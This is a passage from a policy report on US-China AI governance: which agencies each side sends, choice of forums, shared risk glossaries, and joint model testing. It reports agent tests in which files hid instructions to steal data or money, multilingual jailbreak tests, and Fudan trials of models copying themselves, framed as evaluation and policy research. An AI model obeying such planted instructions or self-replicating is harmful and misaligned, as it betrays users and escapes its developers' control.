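| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Affiliated research institutes | Technical emergency response | Standards and industrial policy | – | – |
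| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds research | – | Innovation policy | Has sent vice ministers to AI safety meetings | – |
| Foreign Ministry | Relies on outside experts | – | – | Represents China on AI governance | – |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Cyber expertise | Cybercrime, infrastructure and intelligence | – | – | – |
| CnAISDA | Some members test models | – | – | Contacts with foreign researchers | – |

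The Cyberspace Administration can keep a generative AI service from the Chinese public. No US agency has that power over American models, including the government's expert evaluator. But the Cyberspace Administration's expertise is mainly in controlling online information rather than in frontier risks. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department.

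CnAISDA is a coalition rather than an agency, so it does not fill this gap. Senior figures such as computer scientist Andrew Yao and Tsinghua University policy scholar Xue Lan helped convene it. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and two research institutes linked to the industry ministry, CAICT and CCID. Several members evaluate models, but the network itself does not. Its members seem to have good relations with Chinese AI companies, but not the close working access that CAISI's testers have to American ones.

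This structure causes practical problems for a foreign partner. An agreement with CnAISDA does not settle which member will run a test, and no member can commit the Cyberspace Administration to act on the result. The Beijing Academy would also be an awkward partner for CAISI, because in 2025 the US government put the academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push China to gather its testing capacity into a smaller group of members with more authority.

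Chinese negotiators may also have little control over the institutions that matter. The Foreign Ministry lacks the rank to direct the Cyberspace Administration or the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency whose influence over AI is growing. Some of the most important people rarely meet foreign officials. They include Cai Qi, who runs President Xi's office and sits on the Party commission above the Cyberspace Administration, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science and technology policy.

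Since no single body is enough, each government could name two for any function it wants to share, one to do the technical work and one to act on the findings. For model testing, the American pair might be CAISI and the leadership of the Commerce Department, and the Chinese pair the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Cyberspace Administration. The match would still be uneven, because Commerce can restrict a model's export but cannot license its release at home. Chinese officials could therefore promise more than their American counterparts.

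### Why the Geneva talks failed

The American and Chinese governments had no settled counterparts when they first met to discuss AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American team. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the science and industry ministries, the planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration took part in a supporting role.

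The delegations did not match, but accounts differ on how. MacCarthy and Schonander describe American technical experts facing Chinese political officials, which led the conversation to turn to politics and trade. Asia Society describes generalists on both sides and says technical expertise was sorely lacking. Neither account fully fits the delegation lists. On the American side, Chhabra and Center specialised in technology and national security, but neither ran a body that tested models. Diplomats led the Chinese delegation, which also included agencies with technical staff.

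The two sides differed more clearly in what they wanted from the meeting. Geopolitechs compares China's approach to earlier climate talks, which were technical but also served to steady the wider relationship. The US government wanted a specialised channel for safety, misuse and security risks. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to US restrictions, including controls on chips. Both governments called the talks constructive, but the talks produced no joint statement or project.

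A better-matched meeting might still have achieved little, because neither delegation had much power to carry out a technical agreement. The Foreign Ministry could not order Chinese regulators to adopt a test, and CAISI's predecessor could not block a model's release.

The Geneva group never held a second round. Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons at a leaders' meeting in Lima that November, and Trump took office two months later. The channel ended when the State Department's envoy post disappeared. Asia Society blames the collapse mainly on the staffing of the talks, which depended on diplomats and White House officials rather than institutions that worked on frontier models. CAISI's testing work continued after its name changed in 2025, which gives this explanation some support.

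A permanent technical office would have kept the staff and their knowledge, but it probably would not have kept the dialogue going. The new administration showed little interest in AI safety talks with China, and Geopolitechs reports that the two sides dealt mainly with chips and computing power. The eight months without a second meeting under Biden suggest the channel was already weak.

### Who came in September and November 2026

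Conditions had improved by the Beijing summit in May 2026, which Singer (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thought was a much better time to start the conversation than 2024. The early plans for the next talks also included people with more relevant jobs. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Bessent would lead for the United States, probably opposite Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade with Washington, with Ding Xuexiang as a possible alternative to He. A source told Chen that Kratsios and the Chinese science minister, Yin Hejun, might also attend.

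The meeting took place on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York and lasted about eight hours. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) names four participants: Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for the United States, and He and Li Chenggang, a senior trade negotiator, for China. All four are economic officials, and they discussed tariffs and trade as well as AI. The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes economic and trade consultations and mentions AI only in its closing sentence. Neither account mentions anyone from CAISI, the Energy Department or CnAISDA, though technical staff may have attended without publicity.

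The agenda was narrower than in Geneva. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks.

Bessent wanted the November dialogue to include an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders agreed to the dialogue later that week at their Washington summit. Exchanging testing methods would be hard without people who test models. Yet on 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the governments had not given a separate date for the dialogue or said who would staff the new incident channel (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

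Bessent travelled to Shenzhen and afterwards described what the leaders had agreed about military AI, but AsiaOne's report of his remarks does not name an AI delegation. On 24 November, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month. It is therefore unclear whether officials held a separate AI session in November, or who attended if they did.

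The 2026 talks have fixed only part of the mismatch in Geneva, where the delegations had different purposes. Bessent and He are regular counterparts of similar standing, and both can take a proposal to their leaders. But as far as outsiders can tell, the talks still lack AI expertise, since the named officials at the New York meeting were all trade and finance specialists.

Assigning AI talks to trade negotiators also ties the talks to trade disputes. In September, Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so the same negotiators will have to return to tariffs repeatedly. The two leaders are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

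MacCarthy and Schonander want the United States to send someone of the same rank as China's representative, along with qualified experts from the main agencies. Asia Society suggests watching for Zeng Yi, who leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and has advised the United Nations on AI. His presence would suggest that Beijing wants a technical conversation. Including CAISI or the national laboratories would suggest the same about Washington.

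### Choosing where to meet

Forums differ in who may join, what they can decide and what can stop them, so a forum that suits one governance function may be useless for another.

| Forum | Who may join | What it can decide | What shuts it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral talks | The two governments and anyone they invite | Whatever the delegations have authority to promise | A change of president, or a dispute over trade or chips |
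| Network of institutes | National AI safety institutes and similar offices; China is not a member | Shared test methods and research priorities | Loss of money, staff or political support at home |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states, with companies and researchers | Nothing binding | Loss of UN support; a boycott by a major power would weaken it |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | States that sign up; the United States has not | Only what its members accept | Loss of Chinese support |
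| Track II dialogue | Experts whom the organisers invite | Recommendations | Loss of funding, visas or permission to attend |
| Third-country host | Whoever accepts the host's invitation | Whatever the guests have authority to promise | Pressure on the host to take sides |

Bilateral talks are the best place for sensitive information that two governments want to keep between themselves. But they are fragile, because either leader can end them, and they leave out the EU, the UK and everyone else who would be affected by the results.

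A network of institutes is better suited to technical work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024, shares research and develops testing practices. Its founders included US, British, EU and Singaporean bodies but no Chinese one, an omission MacCarthy and Schonander regret. Admitting CnAISDA would raise the question of who speaks for it, since the other members are government offices. Inviting one Chinese laboratory to a single exercise would avoid that problem and require less political approval.

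The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the opposite strengths. The General Assembly created it by resolution, and El Salvador's and Estonia's UN ambassadors chaired the first session in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to include all member states alongside companies, civil society and researchers. The next session is in New York in May 2027. A forum this open can give common terms wide legitimacy, but nobody can safely share sensitive test results there, and it meets too rarely to handle urgent warnings.

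China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization is harder to judge because it has no track record yet. Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in November 2025. According to Asia Times, the countries that formed AI partnerships with China at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 were mainly from the Global South. Beijing wants to handle AI governance through this organization and the UN, but given Kratsios's stance on global governance, a bilateral agreement that depended on either body would probably fail in Washington. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore propose keeping the US-China talks separate from both the Chinese plan and a US-led coalition on AI rules that was raised at a G7 meeting.

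A third country can host meetings and send the invitations, so that neither rival has to be seen going to the other. Singapore is well placed to do this. It belongs to the institute network, has its own testing programme, and in April 2025 hosted a conference where researchers from American and Chinese institutions, among others, agreed on priorities for safety research. But a neutral venue cannot make up for a weak delegation, and the 2024 talks in Switzerland failed for reasons that no host could have fixed.

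Organisers can combine these forums or move from one to another. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that bilateral talks could grow into what the OECD calls a trans-governmental network, in which specialised regulators from several countries meet often and get to know one another. Such a network needs no treaty, but the same specialists must keep attending, which is difficult for a US government that replaces its senior officials with each new administration.

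### Do private exchanges last, and do they reach anyone?

Supporters of privately funded research exchange believe it survives political breaks better than official channels do, and the record since 2024 mostly supports this. The governments held one official AI dialogue in May 2024 and no others until September 2026. Li's essay in China Focus describes technical work between researchers as increasing in 2025, when policy cooperation broke down. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, a conversation recorded in mid-2026, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman drew on their seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, which has therefore continued through two changes of US president.

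This evidence is biased towards exchanges that survived, because those that collapsed leave fewer people to describe them. It also doesn't show that private money is the reason for survival. Another possible reason is that unofficial groups are numerous, so one can fail without ending all contact, whereas a single White House decision can end an official channel. Unofficial groups are also less independent than their funding suggests. Many of the Chinese participants work for universities and laboratories that answer to the state, and Beijing can stop them from attending. Washington can obstruct exchanges too, by refusing visas or by listing a Chinese institution, as it did the Beijing Academy. Private exchange has survived official indifference, but it is much less certain that it would survive a deliberate attempt by either government to end it.

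The usual objection to Track II meetings, that they rarely reach anyone who can make a decision, applies more to the American side. China's Foreign Ministry depends heavily on outside experts, and Xue Lan, who helped convene CnAISDA, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Ideas from these meetings can therefore reach Chinese diplomats fairly easily, although those diplomats cannot direct the stronger ministries. By contrast, Asia Society reports that US officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers, even at conferences both attended.

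The preparations for the September talks are the best counterexample. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI, sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals, according to a source who spoke to Chen. In late August, officials and experts also discussed limits on AI at a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing. People preparing a government negotiation therefore made direct use of at least one unofficial channel.

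Mundie's role is weaker evidence than it first appears, however, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold talks, and Mundie was carrying American proposals to China. That is different from persuading either government to adopt the experts' own work, such as the joint glossaries and statements that some dialogues have produced. The objection seems right when leaders are not interested in talking. Once they are, an existing Track II group can save months because its members already know whom to call.

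Organisers can make a meeting's conclusions more likely to be used by choosing who will receive them before choosing topics. Each meeting should have an official in each government who has agreed to receive its conclusions, preferably one whose agency could use them. A funder can easily check this by asking who received the last meeting's conclusions, what those officials did with them and whether they still hold their posts.

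## Agreeing on risk terms and a common assessment of evidence

A shared vocabulary easily passes both screening questions. It has to come early because two laboratories cannot compare tests for "loss of control" if one counts a jammed delivery robot and the other counts only systems that nobody can shut down. Some Chinese scholars want this work done. One at Tsinghua University, quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina, calls a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and includes terminology in a short list of narrower topics for the two countries to discuss.

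### How two teams build a glossary

The main example comes from a Track II dialogue that the Brookings Institution (a Washington research organisation) and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run since 2019. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the teams wanted "parallel glossaries", one by each side, so that each could understand exactly what the other meant. The project is much easier to agree on because neither team has to accept the other's definitions.

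Building such a glossary takes five steps:

1. Choose the terms. In Munich in February 2025 the two sides put forward 20 terms about AI risk and then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).
2. Write parallel definitions. Each team works in its own language and from its own sources. The Chinese entries on military AI draw on the national committee for scientific terms and on a paper that China submitted to the United Nations.
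3. Mark disagreements. The teams look for cases that one definition covers and the other leaves out.
4. Translate back. A translator who has not seen the original turns the translated entry back into the first language, a common check in survey research. Any change of meaning then shows up.
5. Revise. Brookings published its first definitions in August 2024, added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

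Comparing definitions is useful because the same term can cover different events, as "loss of control" does. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition of the term for AI and built one from ordinary usage. Under that definition, control is lost when a thing fails to work by set rules or human wishes, or when people lose the ability to operate and manage it. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, an expert survey that many governments backed, reserves the term for systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". A factory robot that ignores its program for ten minutes, until a worker unplugs it, fits the Chinese definition but not the international one. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams returned to the term in February 2026, according to Tsinghua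 CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026).

Official definitions of autonomous weapons differ even more. The US Defense Department defines them as systems that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". China's 2022 paper for the UN divides them into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" weapons. To count as unacceptable, a weapon must, among other things, lack human control "during the entire process of executing a task" and be impossible to stop. A drone that picks and attacks its own targets but that its operator can recall would meet the US definition of an autonomous weapon, while China would class it as acceptable. Both governments could therefore sign a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons without agreeing on whether it covers that drone.

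### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (protection from accidents and malfunctions) and security (protection from attackers and threats to the state). A June 2026 collection of essays by Tsinghua CISS uses it for both "AI safety" and "international security," so English speakers can miss a change from one subject to the other. An American may come to a meeting on AI *anquan* expecting to discuss models that deceive their developers, while a Chinese participant has prepared to discuss foreign cyberattacks or banned content.

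Translation can also erase the English distinction between safety and security. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal a change of emphasis, but the Chinese word *anquan* can translate both "safety" and "security". Chinese nuclear experts dealt with the same problem by using a separate word, *anbao*, for nuclear security. Chinese has no equally settled pair of terms for AI, so a glossary should state each time whether the danger comes from an accident, an attacker or the content of an answer.

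The breadth of *anquan* helps explain why China's risk lists include political content. A 2024 standard from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, lists 31 risks for generative AI services. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state. The government-linked institute CAICT initially filed hazardous chemicals under "content security", in a sub-category with gambling and pornography, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In US documents from the Biden years, the question was how much more a model would help someone build a chemical weapon than an internet search would. A model could pass a Chinese content test by refusing banned questions and still give dangerous help when someone rephrases them.

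American lists of AI risks also include political items. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for testing whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points, and that September CAISI measured how often models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated them. The plan also recommended removing references to misinformation from the US government's AI risk framework.

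A joint list of AI risks should leave political content to each country's own rules. It can include dangers that both governments already recognise, such as help with chemical weapons or malware, and the theft of model weights (a model's trained parameters). Mass persuasion is harder to classify. US developers have treated it as a dangerous capability, while Chinese rules put extra duties on services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. These concerns overlap, but an official in Beijing may count criticism of the Party as harmful persuasion. The two sides should leave persuasion off the list until they can agree on examples.

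### "Super Intelligence" and "AI" in the September texts

The US and Chinese governments published separate accounts of what they agreed during Xi's state visit in September 2026. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua and the State Council published a list of eight results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the AI passages from both accounts, which match almost word for word, except for the name of the technology.

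| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the new channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The accounts also differ on whether the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The White House said that Trump and Xi would both use it, according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes no agreement on terminology. When a reporter asked about the new term, China's Foreign Ministry replied that it took the US position seriously and respected the American wording, but it used the ordinary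 Chinese term for artificial intelligence throughout its reply.

This ambiguity was useful at the summit because neither side had to delay the agreement over a word. Trump could keep the term he prefers because, he says, "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". Chinese officials could accept the dialogue without renaming anything in their laws. The May summit in Beijing had produced similar differences. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the White House listed rare earths among the results, while China's main account did not mention them.

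Ambiguity is a bigger problem in an urgent alert. The White House uses "super intelligence" as a new name for all AI, but researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human abilities. Suppose an American official reports an "SI incident" after an ordinary AI agent has damaged a bank's software. A Chinese translator could choose *chaoji zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for superhuman AI, and alarm the message's readers. The abbreviation is also ambiguous, since a 2024 Chinese-language glossary by Tsinghua CISS uses "SI" for swarm intelligence, the collective behaviour of many simple units.

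The wording could also give a government an excuse for failing to warn about an attack that used a modest model, since it could argue that the channel covered only "super intelligence". A related danger is that officials mistake an accident for an attack. Tsinghua CISS warns that rival powers could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation, and a badly translated alert would make that more likely.

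Officials could fix most of this by adding one sentence to the channel's operating rules saying that "SI" and "AI" mean the same thing in its messages. Each government could keep its own term in public. Officials would still have to define "incident" because, as Stan points out, the White House fact sheet does not.

### From shared words to shared evidence

Governments that define a danger in the same way can still disagree about whether it exists. Since 2023, scientists have made four main attempts to give governments a common assessment of the evidence or a common set of research priorities.

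| | Who took part | What they produced | Role of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | About 100 experts, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | A survey of evidence on misuse, malfunctions and wider social risks, with no policy recommendations | Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers for the first edition |
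| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, including two Americans and two Chinese | An annual assessment for the UN Global Dialogue, under a mandate that excludes prescribing policy | The General Assembly appointed the members |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | 88 signatories from 11 countries | Research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release | Singapore's government hosted the conference |
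| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior Chinese and Western scientists, at five meetings since October 2023 | Joint statements, including five "red lines" agreed in Beijing in March 2024 | None in the drafting |

The International AI Safety Report is the best model for a joint assessment because it records disagreements as well as shared conclusions. In the 2025 edition, its authors agreed that AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, but disagreed about how likely this was in the following years. Negotiators could likewise list each claim, the evidence for it and who dissents. They would need to update their assessment often. Bengio's team issued two interim updates in late 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up with the technology.

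Political support for these assessments is weaker than scientific support. American and Chinese nominees both sat on the advisory panel for the 2025 report, but the US government declined to back the 2026 edition. In February 2026 it also voted against appointing the members of the UN panel, whom the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. The panel was to present its first report at the Global Dialogue in Geneva that July. A Chinese official can easily cite a UN assessment, but an American one has reason to avoid it. Negotiators in the bilateral talks could instead cite the underlying studies, without asking either government to endorse the body that collected them.

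Signing the Singapore Consensus requires less agreement, since researchers can agree that a question deserves study without agreeing on the answer. The International Dialogues on AI Safety went further in their Beijing statement, which named five things AI systems should not do: copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power improperly, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously, or deceive their developers and regulators. China Focus reports that the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, which Bengio and Andrew Yao attended, again discussed deception by AI systems.

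The Beijing statement's red lines name dangers but include no test for whether a model has crossed one, and researchers soon reached conflicting conclusions about self-replication. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. They concluded that AI had crossed the red line. In April 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute divided the ability into smaller tasks, such as buying computing power and copying weights out of a protected system, and judged that models did not yet pose a credible threat. Both findings could be correct, because the Fudan models only had to copy themselves on a machine they could already access, and the Beijing statement does not specify which kind of test counts.

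Agreement among the four projects is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share many participants. Bengio, for example, chaired the International AI Safety Report, was lead author of the Singapore Consensus and took part in the International Dialogues. People who think the risks are exaggerated are also less likely to attend a safety meeting or sign its statement. The projects show that prominent scientists in both countries can agree on a text, but not that their professions or governments agree.

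### Does similar wording mean similar practice?

Official documents give a different view, because governments and companies mostly write them for domestic readers. For *Promising Topics*, eight researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The set included laws, standards, company white papers and technical reports on models, but not international declarations. The researchers read each document line by line in its original language and tagged passages by the risk or governance method discussed, which produced 430 quotations. Two of the researchers independently graded how much China and the United States agreed on each topic, then discussed their differences until they reached consensus.

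| Agreement | Risks | Governance methods |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Robustness, bias, explainability, dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity | Evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, input controls, liability, pilot schemes |

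Agreement on reliability is high partly because standards bodies had already defined the term before diplomats became involved. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as "the ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", wording it took from an international standard.

The American half of the comparison is dated. Federal executive branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations, and the most important of these documents was Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked. The researchers acknowledge this problem and the lack of a formal measure of agreement between coders. The study gives a good account of what the two countries had written by early 2024, but it is less useful for judging what they would agree on now.

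It also shows that the same words can describe different practices. Both countries called for standardised evaluations, but US documents emphasised weapons and cyberattacks, while Chinese tests focused more on politically sensitive content. Both also mentioned outside auditors, but American companies had promised independent testing, while the Chinese texts mostly treated third-party testing as optional, for instance for a company that could not test its own system.

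Registration rules differed more. Biden's order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Chinese rules required providers to file algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A very powerful model that a company used only internally would have fallen under the American rule but probably not the Chinese one, while a small but popular chatbot would probably have fallen under only the Chinese rule. An agreement that both countries "support registration" would have hidden this difference.

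In *Beyond the AI arms race*, the political scientist Turbov (2026) is more optimistic about differences in method. The Cambridge project behind the essay analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), over ten years. It found that the bodies shared priorities such as accountability, data protection and security cooperation but pursued them by different means. Turbov calls this "functional equivalence". ASEAN, for example, wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum relies on officials to approve AI-assisted decisions. In Turbov's view, both approaches let people examine, contest and correct the decisions.

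Functional equivalence is close to the idea of a function that transfers, but a policy document can show only the intended function. A notice that AI helped reject a loan does not give the applicant a way to challenge the decision. Turbov also argues that the bodies reached similar priorities independently, which would make the agreement durable. But their memberships overlap heavily, and by Turbov's account the G20 endorsed principles that the OECD had written. The priorities are mostly broad, such as health and climate, so the study provides little evidence of whether rivals agree on the dangers of frontier models.

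Someone who knew only that CAISI's new name omitted the word "safety" might have made the reverse mistake and concluded that the United States had stopped testing for safety risks.

Having both sides classify the same cases is a better test of whether they agree on risk terms than comparing their written definitions. Each side could classify ten short descriptions, such as a model that copies its weights to an outside server, a chatbot that insults a political leader, or a hospital system that fails for an hour, before seeing the other's answers. If the answers match, the two sides can tolerate different wording. Any mismatches show them which cases to discuss, and identical definitions will not help much until they do.

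### Keeping the terms in use

A glossary needs named editors who can answer questions and change entries. The EU and the United States had such a group in their Trade and Technology Council, a forum of senior officials. According to the Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, a subgroup of experts invited outside comments on the glossary, then added 13 terms and amended 24 for the second edition. A US-China glossary would need one editor on each side and a deputy who could take over after a change of government. Each editor should control only their own country's definitions, so that neither can rewrite the other's position.

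Shared risk terms and assessments have to be revised when national rules change, as well as on a regular schedule. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one 2024 draft of its generative AI standard and removed the reference from a later one. Anyone who relied on the earlier draft would have overstated how much the two countries agreed. An annual review, with an extra one whenever either country changes a major rule, would catch most such changes.

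The Brookings-Tsinghua glossary still has no formal route into official use. Li's essay in China Focus notes that there is no mechanism for bringing the glossary's definitions into NIST's work, and proposes permanent contacts between the dialogue and both NIST and TC260. American and Chinese standards bodies also sit together on the AI standards committee run by ISO and IEC.

The best way to agree on a definition depends on the term. *Promising Topics* recommends using standards bodies for commercial product safety, which includes reliability and robustness, and leaving national security subjects to talks between governments. International standards usually take years to write, so the offices that will send and receive an urgent alert should agree directly on the few terms it depends on.

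## Testing models together or by comparable methods

Even if two governments agree on what counts as help with a cyberattack, their laboratories still need to measure it in the same way. Governments also have to decide separately about each thing they might share, because a government may be willing to publish advice on writing test questions but not to let foreigners use an unreleased model.

### A ladder of sharing

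The table lists six things that laboratories can share, from least to most sensitive. The order reflects the four risks of cooperation that Bucknall and colleagues describe.

| What laboratories share | Example | What each institution needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Rules for writing questions, running the model and scoring answers | Staff who run such tests, and permission to describe their work |
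| Testing software | Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot | Engineers who can check the code for hidden access and repair faults |
| Harmless test items | Tasks about fraud or privacy in several languages | Translators, and a way to keep some items unpublished |
| Results | Failure rates, or the model's answer to each item | Authority to release findings, and rules on who else may see them |
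| Model access | Use of a model before its release | The developer's consent, export clearance and secure computers |
| Items on weapons or cyberattack | Tasks that show whether a model could help make a pathogen | Security-cleared staff, and approval from national security agencies |

A laboratory can share methods and software by publishing them. Inspect and Moonshot are open-source, so a Chinese laboratory can use either without permission. Methods for drawing out a model's best performance are an exception because they are more sensitive.

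Harmless test items reveal no secrets, but they lose their value if developers train models on them. Bucknall and colleagues note that overlap between training and test data can inflate scores. Partners therefore have to keep some items back and name someone to guard them. In December 2024 the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a workshop on safety testing for researchers from more than six countries. The workshop's summary calls jointly built, open test suites a particularly promising project but warns that formal testing standards may be premature.

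Test results vary widely in sensitivity. An overall score is usually safe to send abroad, but a full record of a model breaking into a company network is close to a set of instructions for doing it. Partners may have to share only totals from tests like this.

Giving a partner access to a model puts both sides at risk. The developer could lose its technology, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that a hostile partner could also tamper with the computers that run the test. Rivals should share only the rules for writing and scoring test items on weapons or cyberattacks, not the items themselves, as with biological test items.

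### What the joint exercises found

The fullest record of governments testing models together comes from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025, changed its mandate and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (CADE, *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States.

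According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the first two joint testing exercises took place in November 2024 and February 2025. The second tested whether safeguards hold in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A third model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language checked the grades.

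On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The report does not identify which model had which score. Answers in other languages were usually slightly less safe than those in English, and every language came within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. On privacy, however, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

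The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests. The first set gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were open requests for help with fraud. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The larger, closed-weight agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight one in about 23%. These rates are far lower than those in the second exercise, but the tasks and models also differed.

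The other set measured hacking skill in two open-weight models. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran these tests, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) partly records. The United States was not among the listed participants, but the three teams used a version of one hacking test that the US government's CAISI had built and published, so a government can evidently contribute a method without taking part.

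Both reports treat the scores as less important than what the institutes learned about testing. Several causes could make two honest laboratories reach different results:

- Scoring. In the third exercise, one automatic judge disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. Some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which people marked as a failure and some automatic judges as a pass. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter. An automatic judge could therefore distort a comparison between English and Chinese results.
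- Law and culture. One prompt in the second exercise tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canadian annotators pointed out that its copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was perfectly legal there.
- Incompetence that looks like safety. Agents were sometimes harder to hijack in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team concluded that they were simply worse at carrying out the hidden instructions, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.
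- Faulty test environments. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed hacking attempts and 13% of the other's. In one task the instructions named a file that did not exist, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

The institutes have continued this work in smaller groups. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) jointly tested whether agents leak sensitive data during routine work, without any attack. They chose the subject because the third exercise had shown that even harmless requests can lead agents to mishandle such data.

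The exercises show that governments with quite different AI laws can follow the same test plan. They are weaker evidence that rivals could do so, because the partners were on friendly terms and the tests involved little secret information. Most of the models had open weights, and most of the tasks came from public collections.

### Telling a real difference from chance

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory test the same model, each on its own random sample of 200 items from the same large pool. The American laboratory records 24 failures (12%) and the Chinese laboratory 36 (18%). An official who sees only the percentages might conclude that the Chinese test is stricter.

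The usual check is to calculate how much the difference could vary by chance. Its standard error is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 200) ≈ 0.036,

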